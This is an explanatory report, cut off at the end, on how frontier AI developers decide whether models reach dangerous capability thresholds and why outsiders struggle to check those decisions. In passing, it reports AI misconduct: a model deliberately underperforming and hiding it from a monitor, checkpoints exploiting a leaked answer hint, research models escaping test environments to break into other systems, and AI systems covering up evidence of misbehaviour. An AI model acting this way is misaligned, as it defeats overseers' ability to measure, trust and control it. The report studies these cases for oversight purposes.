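# Who can judge whether an AI system has reached a capability threshold: evidence and expertise inside the AI companies

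## Capability thresholds and how a company decides that one has been reached

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies train them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The models' skills can be used for harm as well as good. A model that can help a student fix a failed laboratory protocol may also help someone grow a pathogen, and a model that finds bugs for a browser's maker can also find them for an attacker.

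Many developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out in advance what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Most frameworks name capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. A company's decision about whether a model has reached a threshold is called a determination. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels: High, for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for abilities that could open unprecedented ones. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

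The practice dates from 2023, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea. Anthropic published the first framework that September. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, but substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had done so by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds.

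Legislators have since built on these voluntary documents in the EU's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, explain in it how they define and assess their thresholds, and comply with it.

### What a threshold looks like

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), current since July, sets a threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, such weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background.

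A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria, which the company restated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The first is that the model can find zero-day flaws (those the software's maker does not yet know about) and turn them into exploits, or working attacks, "of all severity levels" across "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. Hardened systems are those with extra defences. The second is that the model can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

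Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", resulting in additional "expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. METR reproduces this wording from version 3.0 of the framework. Google DeepMind announced version 3.1, which adds a further set of levels in some domains, in an April 2026 addition to an earlier post (Google DeepMind, 2025).

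None of the three passages gives a number for how much help is significant or how many systems make "many", and that is normal. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition, quantitative or qualitative. For the most serious actions, such as pausing development, the frameworks repeatedly used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", and the reviewers often could not tell who had the final say.

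The exact percentages deserve only modest weight. They are based on what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that. At least one company, Anthropic, has since rewritten its framework, and the grading standard comes from a proposal by one of the study's own authors. The finding about wording is more reliable because anyone can check it by reading the frameworks.

Companies also have a decent reason to word thresholds loosely, because a benchmark score that looked alarming when a company chose it can become routine within a year or two. OpenAI has already retired the tests it used to assess the High level in cybersecurity, because its models scored too near the top for the tests to tell them apart. Microsoft defends the qualitative thresholds in its framework by arguing that the science is still immature. According to METR, xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative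 benchmarks, unlike most of their peers. European guidance also favors measurement, and companies that sign the Code of Practice under the AI Act commit to defining measurable risk tiers. If a threshold is flexible, somebody has to decide whether each model meets its description.

### The steps of a determination

The developer writes the threshold and can revise it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of versions, which lists, for example, a May 2026 revision to its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. At this stage, outsiders can therefore read the same wording as the company.

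That stops being true with the threat model, the account of who might misuse the system, how, and where they would get stuck without it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview of practice among that industry body's member developers, describes threat modelling as continuous work with specialists in each field. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example. (A system card is a developer's published report of its tests and determinations for a model; GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's flagship, released in September 2026.) OpenAI hypothesizes that novices who want a biological weapon fail mainly because they lack hands-on laboratory skill, so it tests for that skill. It also worked out three detailed scenarios for testing its safeguards, each with a different pathogen and attacker. It has shown these only to a few trusted outsiders, because they could help an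 attacker. If the hypothesis about laboratory skill is wrong, the scores from tests based on it will mislead, and most people who might object can see only an outline of the threat model.

Next the developer picks its tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes methods that take different amounts of effort. The easiest is to compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the company has already judged safe enough. A more demanding method tests for a specific bottleneck, such as laboratory skill. In the most demanding, the company simulates a large part of the threat, for example by giving novices a harmless version of the task and comparing the success of those who have the model with those who don't. The developer chooses which tests count and can change them between models. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations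 will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

For Astra, OpenAI retired two of its three tests for Critical biological ability and added three new ones with unpublished experimental data. One of the retired tests asked the model to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without telling it how many would. But a variable name in the test environment contained the phrase "single_true", and some checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) inferred from it that only one would. OpenAI's staff learned this by reading the transcripts, and nobody could have learned it from the score alone.

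A score also depends on how hard the testers try. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools or further training, and it is easy to do badly. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, although it judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, since more prompting, extra training or longer runs might reveal greater capability.

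Safety training also makes capabilities harder to measure, because a model that refuses a dangerous question scores the same as one that does not know the answer. Developers can address this by testing a "helpful-only" version, which has not learned to refuse and which outsiders can test only if the developer gives them access. Or they can count every refusal as a correct answer, which gives a deliberately high estimate.

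A newer worry is that a model might deliberately underperform on the tests. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately failed questions, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment tested what Astra could do when instructed, and gives no evidence that it underperformed in the real tests. But OpenAI, which is better placed than anyone else to detect covert underperformance, concluded that it would probably not catch it reliably.

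Then comes the comparison with people. OpenAI sets what it calls an indicative threshold for each test, in most of its laboratory tests the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. These are Astra's results on the four tests for High biological ability:

| Test | Expert bar | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
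| Published laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra clears the bar on three of the four tests, but it clears the tacit-knowledge bar only if OpenAI counts refusals as correct. The bars are based on small panels: 36 virologists for the first test, 19 scientists for the second and 12 for the last. For tacit knowledge, the bar is the score that the experts' most common answers would earn. OpenAI set provisional bars for the new tests of Critical biological ability after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting them was difficult.

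These calculations alone don't determine whether a model has reached the threshold. The High threshold concerns whether a novice could create a known biological threat with the model's help, and beating specialists at written troubleshooting questions doesn't establish that. Based on three results out of four, OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution, and added that laboratory studies with real people might change its mind. Anthropic acknowledged the same difficulty in February 2026, when it wrote that ruling out its threshold for AI research took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

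At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do in response. The board and the Trust learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is necessary only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and management takes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Neither procedure gives a vote to an external evaluator or a public authority.

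The system card comes last, and it is the only evidence most readers have. The developer writes it and decides what to include. OpenAI describes the part of Astra's card on safeguards as a public summary of a longer internal report. After publishing the card, OpenAI changed it on three dates in September, once to correct scores from a misconfigured health evaluation.

### The cyber determination for GPT-6 Astra

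On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal evaluations from the preceding few days and on expert assessments. As a result, the company tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

That day, outsiders could read the threshold and the list of precautions, but little else. OpenAI gave no scores and did not name the tests or the experts. The model was not publicly available, so nobody could try it independently, though OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the company's evidence as preliminary.

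On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. This time there was some evidence to examine. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, briefed journalists the same day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Part of the evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public set of known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. OpenAI distrusted this result because the flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it had built a private version with 20 severe flaws that became known more recently. On that version, Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. The rest of the evidence, which was the most direct, came from expert-supervised trials in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser's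 protections and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

Outsiders could inspect ExploitBench but could not run Astra on it, and the newer test was private. OpenAI understandably did not name the browser or the operating system, because the flaws might still be open to attack. Outsiders could still compare the public evidence with the threshold, and the two match only loosely. The first half of the threshold concerns exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems, while the public evidence covered one browser, one operating system and one JavaScript engine. OpenAI may have had more evidence, or may have thought this enough to infer the rest, but it did not explain that part of its reasoning.

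The system card followed on 3 September with more detail. OpenAI reports that Astra first broke the browser after 29 hours, on a build that turned out to lack some of the real product's protections, and needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra broke the operating system within 12 hours. The supervising experts could not offer ideas or steer the research. The card also gives a concrete example of the problems suspected in ExploitBench. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that to get in.

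The card also contains the only outside check on Astra's offensive skill. Irregular, a security company, ran Astra on 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-day flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

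This does not refute OpenAI's determination. Irregular worked without public internet access, while OpenAI's own experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, and "fully hardened" may be a stricter category than "hardened". But the threshold depends on the word "hardened", and two teams with direct access to the model reported different results against targets they described in nearly the same way. OpenAI does not reconcile these results in the card. Doing so would require the names and configurations of the targets and a record of how much effort each team put in.

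Outside researchers could not easily check OpenAI's judgement after public release either. OpenAI's published results on the newer V8 flaws came from Astra with the permissions of Daybreak Blue, the company's access programme for defensive security work. At launch, OpenAI allowed only a small group of testers to use the model for advanced cybersecurity. A researcher with an ordinary subscription could test only a more restricted system than the one OpenAI had judged.

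## Why the evidence and the expertise are inside the companies

OpenAI controlled nearly everything an outside researcher would have needed to check its cyber determination for Astra, including access to the model without its restrictions. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, the computer-security researcher Thorsten Holz argues that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. He gives an example from 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but adds that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

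### What the evidence consists of

At least seven kinds of evidence bear on a determination, and outsiders can do more with some of them than with others.

| Evidence | Why it starts inside the company | What outsiders can do without the company's help |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | The company saves them during training | Train a different model, for close to $1 billion |
| Models without safeguards | Releasing them would be dangerous | Remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public |
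| Training records | The company chooses the data and the rewards | Estimate the total computing power |
| Logs of internal deployment | Only the company's staff use the model | Almost nothing |
| Trials with people | The company has the model first | Repeat the trial on the released model, at high cost |
| Incident records | The company runs the monitoring | Investigate, if the incident reaches someone else's systems |
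| Measures of how far AI speeds up staff | The staff work there | Estimate headcount and computing use, or study other workers |

Trials with people are the easiest of these to repeat. A university could run its own trial with novices and a released model, but it would need laboratory space, weeks of volunteers' time and experts to grade the results. As an indication of what serious evaluation costs, METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it thought each of its three main lines of work (capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring) could make good use of about $5 million in 2026.

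Tests that need no volunteers can also be expensive, because a model often does better with more computing power. *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (MLex, 2026) reports a July 2026 warning from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute said that cheap tests may understate what a model can do in cybersecurity and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." Even an outsider who pays for a good trial of a released model is testing a system that refuses dangerous questions, and is doing so some time after the company made its decision.

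Outsiders can't recreate a particular checkpoint, however much they spend. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on unreleased systems, put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion, and anyone who spent that much would still end up with a different model. Researchers can practise on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, for instance to stop them refusing requests. Some of the techniques they learn will also work on closed models, but the scores apply only to the models they tested.

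Companies have good reasons not to share these models widely. A thief who stole a checkpoint would avoid the cost of training it, and a model without safeguards will answer questions that safeguards would block. Attackers also target evaluators. METR's *Updates*, a running list of its publications, mentions two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

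Training records are even harder to replace. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, counts 95 notable models for 2025, of which 80 came without their training code and only four with open-source code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the parameter count, training data size or training time for several of their largest models. Outsiders can still estimate the computing power used to train a model from what they know of the hardware. But they can't tell from this whether the answers to a test were in the training data, or which behaviour earned rewards during reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from success and failure.

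METR needed this kind of information when it assessed the risks from AI agents inside four companies in early 2026. It wanted to know whether a company could catch a misbehaving model by reading its written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some of the evidence came from its own experiments, such as testing how models did on four benchmarks when they couldn't reason in writing. But METR also relied on details of the models' architecture, and on statements from the companies that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Experiments on a finished model can make such a statement more or less believable, but the direct evidence is in the training records.

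Logs and incident records describe past events, which nobody can rerun. An agent that once broke out of its test environment may do something quite different when given the same task again. METR collected incidents from public documents such as system cards, private reports by the companies, and cheating it had caught in its own tests. Without the companies' cooperation, it would have had only its own tests and what the companies chose to publish.

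Insiders can look at a company's logs, but that only helps if the logs are complete, and they may not be. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat their logging tools as critical to security.

The last kind of evidence, how much faster a company's staff work with a model's help, matters most for thresholds on automated AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks are a weak guide to this. Most test software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as deciding which ideas to pursue, and a high score may not translate into faster work in a real organisation. The paper proposes 14 measures to use together.

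How hard these measures are to collect depends heavily on who is collecting them. A company can fairly easily count its researchers, record how it divides its computing power, and work out how much of its research budget goes on capital. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could estimate the first two from public sources. Outsiders could also design staff surveys and time-tracking software, but the company would have to let its staff use them. Only the company can record how often AI makes high-stakes decisions or tries to subvert the company's controls. Some measures are hard even for insiders to collect, such as randomised comparisons of people and AI, or retrospective reviews of how well human oversight worked.

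METR has tried to measure the speed-up from outside the companies, in a trial with software developers. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains why this became difficult. Developers held back some tasks because they expected AI to speed them up, which skewed the sample. Many also now run several agents at once, so the time they take on any one task is a less useful measure than it was. METR is exploring alternatives, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. The most useful transcripts for judging whether a system has reached a threshold would come from the AI company's own researchers, and those are also inside the company.

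### The gap between released and unreleased models

Much of this evidence exists before the model it concerns is released, and some of it concerns models that may never be released. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside their companies before release, according to AI Frontiers. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. The following month OpenAI launched GPT-5 but held back another model that had performed at gold-medal level on the world's leading mathematics competition. OpenAI did not plan to release that model for months, and outsiders knew about it only because the company had announced the result.

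METR's 2026 assessment of the four companies covered their most capable internal models in February and March. METR published it on 19 May, so even the outsiders with the best access gave the public information that was about two months old. In August 2026, 27 days before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned about the model's cyber abilities. Its staff were already using the model by then.

Companies keep models internal for several reasons, including safety testing, which is uncontroversial. AI Frontiers also points to a commercial motive. A model that speeds up AI research is worth more to a company if its competitors don't have it. The commentary therefore predicted that the gap between internal and public models would widen, and that some of the most capable systems might never be released.

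That prediction is plausible, but these examples don't settle it. Companies also earn money by selling access, which gives them a reason to release models sooner, and Astra reached customers within a month of OpenAI's warning. There is also no agreed starting point for measuring the gap. Someone could count from the end of training, the first internal use or the first dangerous test result, and outsiders usually don't know any of these dates.

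Releasing a model doesn't always give outsiders access to it, either. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend critical infrastructure in the United States, still had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after its release, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

The gap also affects when outsiders should assess a company's systems. If a company's most capable system is usually unreleased, a test just before release comes at the wrong time. METR now prefers periodic assessments of a whole company to assessments of one model at its public launch, at least for the risk that models act against their developers' intentions.

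### Why the expertise gathers in the same place

People who want to work on the most capable models mostly have to join a company. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counts for 2025, industry produced 87 by itself and academia produced one. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand, so the list isn't a complete count, but the gap is large enough that some errors in selection wouldn't change the conclusion.

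AI researchers are less concentrated in the companies than the models are. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and they took jobs in academia instead of industry, according to a summary of the same survey, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). The summary calls this a notable reversal, but new professors still can't gain experience with models that no university has.

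Pay helps to explain why governments struggle to hire. IFP's estimates for the US government's testing centre assume a salary of $195,200 per technical employee, the top of the normal federal scale in Washington. IFP says the centre would have to exceed that limit to compete with industry for senior researchers, and that doing so requires special authority. The UK institute offers most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, plus a generous pension. The EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, advertised jobs at between $55,000 and $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, though low tax on EU salaries makes them worth more than they look. The article was written in the office's early days, when its safety unit still had no head, and pay may have changed since.

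Computing power is another attraction. IFP's plan for a well-funded US centre budgets the equivalent of 8% of staff and overhead costs for it, or somewhat under $6 million a year. That would pay for a lot of testing, but it is well below 1% of the cost of a frontier training run. METR doesn't take money from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models, in amounts METR describes as significant, so even an independent evaluator partly depends on the companies to run its tests.

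Company staff also get access to each model first. They can try a checkpoint soon after it is saved, compare it with the previous one, and spend months finding out which prompts and tools bring out its abilities. IFP says this takes a lot of practice because a model's performance increasingly depends on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and organises its work, and testers have to experiment to find the best setup. They then have to read through hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, found the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty.

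Much of this know-how never appears in a published paper. According to IFP, companies keep what they know about frontier capabilities secret because of competition, and what does become public tends to circulate among experts. Some of the know-how is probably also hard to write down. Working at a company doesn't guarantee having it. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its own tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, but it had the models and transcripts it needed to notice the mistake and correct it.

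Outside organisations therefore recruit many of their experts from the companies. Beth Barnes was a researcher at OpenAI for three years before she left in 2022 and founded METR, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. An early hire in the EU AI Office's safety unit came from Google. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that people with the necessary expertise will probably have dealt with the companies at some point in their careers. Hiring from the companies creates conflicts of interest. Some of what these experts know also goes out of date, because they stop seeing a company's methods when they leave.

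Knowledge of the threats is much less concentrated in the companies. Virologists work in universities and hospitals, and many hacking specialists work for security companies or intelligence agencies. IFP expects the US centre to rely on the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security for expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. AI companies also have to bring in such people, as OpenAI did when it surveyed outside experts about its thresholds for Astra. But few people outside the companies have experience in drawing out the full capabilities of the newest models.

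### Staff and money outside the companies

The UK AI Security Institute is the strongest of the public bodies. It has more than 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to the annual report of DSIT, its parent department. It also funds outside research, with more than £15 million in grants by its own account.

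Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (recently given a new name that includes "Super Intelligence"), receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The centre hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, and the replacement resigned a few months later. By November the centre still had no permanent leader, other staff had left, and it had stopped publishing its research.

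IFP puts the centre's funding for the 2026 financial year at about $15 million because it includes a temporary loan from another government fund. It estimates that the centre needs $26 million a year to do a minimal version of its job and $84 million to do everything assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI plan. According to NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026), the parent agency has proposed raising the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million for 2027, which would pay for little more than the minimal version. FedScoop reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, proposed $100 million in July 2026 but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need.

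The EU AI Office has more people but also more to do, because it enforces the law as well as studying models. It employs more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together employ 71 people, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the two units during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

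Among private evaluators, METR has grown fastest in funding. In August 2026 it announced that it had received commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. Its contributions for all of 2024 were $13.6 million, according to a tax filing reviewed by CNBC (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may spread a commitment over several years. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million in new funding. By comparison, the leading AI companies have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people.

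### Whether access or skill is scarcer

Outside the companies, the lack of evidence and the lack of expertise make each other worse. An evaluator who has never seen a company's internal logs doesn't know what they record, so can't ask for the relevant parts. The evaluator makes a vague request, gets a general answer, and learns little about what to ask for next time. IFP describes a similar problem in the US government, where briefings on frontier AI are infrequent, high-level and sanitised because few officials have the expertise or time to press for more.

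Over the past year, METR worked with AI companies before setting out what an outside investigation should cover. In October 2025 it reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had written. By March 2026 one of its researchers had spent three weeks inside Anthropic, trying to defeat the systems that monitor its agents. The assessment of four companies followed in May. In July, after this work, METR published a detailed list of the questions an outside investigation of AI misbehaviour should answer and the access it might require. METR might have written that list without going inside, but it would probably have been worse. In October it reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

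Evaluators and their supporters still disagree about whether the shortage of access or the shortage of people matters more. Some evaluators say access. They admit that they are short of people and can't promise thorough tests for every company at short notice. But much useful work needs few people, such as commenting on a draft framework, going through a checklist of good testing practice, or placing one employee in a company to watch what it does. METR covered four companies with its small staff, and it credits its depth of access for a conclusion that didn't need the caveats of earlier projects.

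Limited access can also make outside evaluators look less capable than they are. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to evaluate Astra in five business days, although at least 20 are often necessary according to a voluntary standard for evaluators. NPR reported that SecureBio cut back its plans and ended up with four days. A thin assessment under those conditions is weak evidence of what its staff could do with more time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

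Others think the bigger problem is that evaluation organisations are too few and too small. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) called these organisations' funding "brittle and unsustainable" and worried that small assessors would come to depend on the companies they assess. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, estimates that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the ecosystem is "not robust enough right now".

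Public bodies add less to the pool of outside experts than their staff numbers suggest, because they draw on it themselves. The EU AI Office has hired METR for technical help with assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems, and the UK institute is one of METR's funders, according to METR. If METR's staff are busy at a company, a regulator may have to wait for them.

Whether access matters more than money and staff depends partly on the type of evidence. Access clearly matters more for incident records, internal logs and training records, because outsiders cannot reconstruct them, however many or skilled they are. Money and staff matter more for trials in which people use released models. Testing an unreleased model properly takes both access and resources, and a company that grants four days of access has provided little of either.

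The balance between companies and evaluators also seems to have shifted during 2026. For most of the field's short history, evaluators asked companies for access. In September Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI endorsed the idea. At the end of the month those two, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord that includes working with an independent auditor or evaluator. If all six did so in any depth, they would soon be competing for the same few dozen organisations. Money alone won't fix that shortage quickly. METR had 20 employees in early 2024 and has at most two and a half times as many now, even though the commitments it raised in six months of 2026 were about five times its contributions in all of 2024.

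## The case for leaving the decision with the developer

If only a few dozen organisations outside the AI companies can assess a frontier model, one answer is to let developers decide whether a model has reached a threshold, since they already have the evidence and the skill. Developers already do this, their industry body has written down methods for it, and the present US administration prefers it to regulation. Few supporters would exclude outsiders completely, but they would leave the final decision with the company.

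### Why the developer might judge best

The argument starts from developers' knowledge of the model, because the right test depends on what is being tested. The Frontier Model Forum explains that a benchmark comparison is usually enough for a model well behind the frontier, so developers can save more demanding tests for stronger models. Developers also have to notice when a model gains a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, since this may change the risk even if the model looks weaker on standard benchmarks. Some of the earliest warnings come during training, when developers can measure how well an unfinished model predicts scientific text, and outsiders who see only the finished model miss them.

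Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI published its August warning about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion. An outside evaluation that met the evaluators' own standard would often have taken at least four weeks, a long time if the company's staff are already using the model.

A developer can drop a test that proves flawed, as OpenAI did with its protein test, while a regulator that had written the test into a rule would have to amend the rule first. The Forum calls its overview a snapshot of a fast-moving science and accepts that any method may be valid if it rigorously connects the evidence to the conclusion. That flexibility is useful, but it also makes it hard to show that a developer has used the wrong method. A developer can also reach its decision without showing anyone else a working attack or a trade secret. The need to protect such information is the usual defence of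 redaction too.

The Forum is describing good practice inside companies, not arguing for excluding outsiders. It also recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, and making clear who is accountable for decisions. So even by the industry's own account, a company is a good judge only if it is organised to protect its assessors from its developers.

The Trump administration's case is mostly about the drawbacks of the alternatives. Executive Order 14365 commits the United States to "a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI", as quoted in Moriarty's critical commentary, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026). In a June 2026 order, the president told the government to work "collaboratively with the private sector", according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). He describes AI as a race with China that has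 no second place, and in September he promised to "never stifle the growth" of the technology, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. On the same day, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

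Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. He warns that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that work as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

These are reasons to be wary of regulation, but none of them is evidence that a company will judge its own model correctly. Leaving the decision with the developer would therefore still require some way to keep the company honest.

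### What a reader can learn from the published documents

Supporters rely on publication, reputation and legal liability for this. Publication, which happens in stages, matters most because customers, journalists and courts can only react to what they know about.

A reader can learn from a safety framework which abilities the company considers dangerous and what it has promised to do about them. A reader who compares versions can also see which promises the company has removed. But a framework does not indicate how close any current model is to a threshold.

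Readers of a system card can compare test results with the threshold and notice when the two match only loosely, as they did for Astra's cyber abilities. They can also spot a dropped test, or an outside evaluator whose results were less alarming than the company's own. But they often can't work out how the company got its results, because details can be scant, as NPR found. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, told NPR that "transparency is quite poor overall right now".

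Sometimes the published tests are too weak to support any conclusion. One independent analyst read OpenAI's biological results for an older model, o1-preview, and couldn't tell whether it met the company's definition of high risk, adding, "I don't know if OpenAI can tell either." Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, which quotes the analyst, argues for more openness and dates from the time of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1.

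In a risk report, a company argues that the danger from its systems is acceptable. A reader can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises and identify which premise matters most. If the company argues that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, for example, the reader can see that the whole case depends on the monitoring and ask what would happen if it failed. But the reader can't find out how often the monitoring has already failed without the company's logs.

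All of this assumes that companies publish their reports on time. Leading developers promised the Biden White House to publish reports for all significant new public releases. Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Some people argued that Google had kept its promise, because the text did not specifically require it to publish the report alongside the model. But as Transformer points out, outsiders did not know during those weeks whether Google had tested the model for dangerous abilities at all. Legislators have since made some disclosure compulsory.

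### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration's main attempt to turn self-regulation into a common standard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump has ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".) Trump signed it on 29 September 2026, along with:

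- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia
- Greg Brockman of OpenAI
- Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX

Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, which ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

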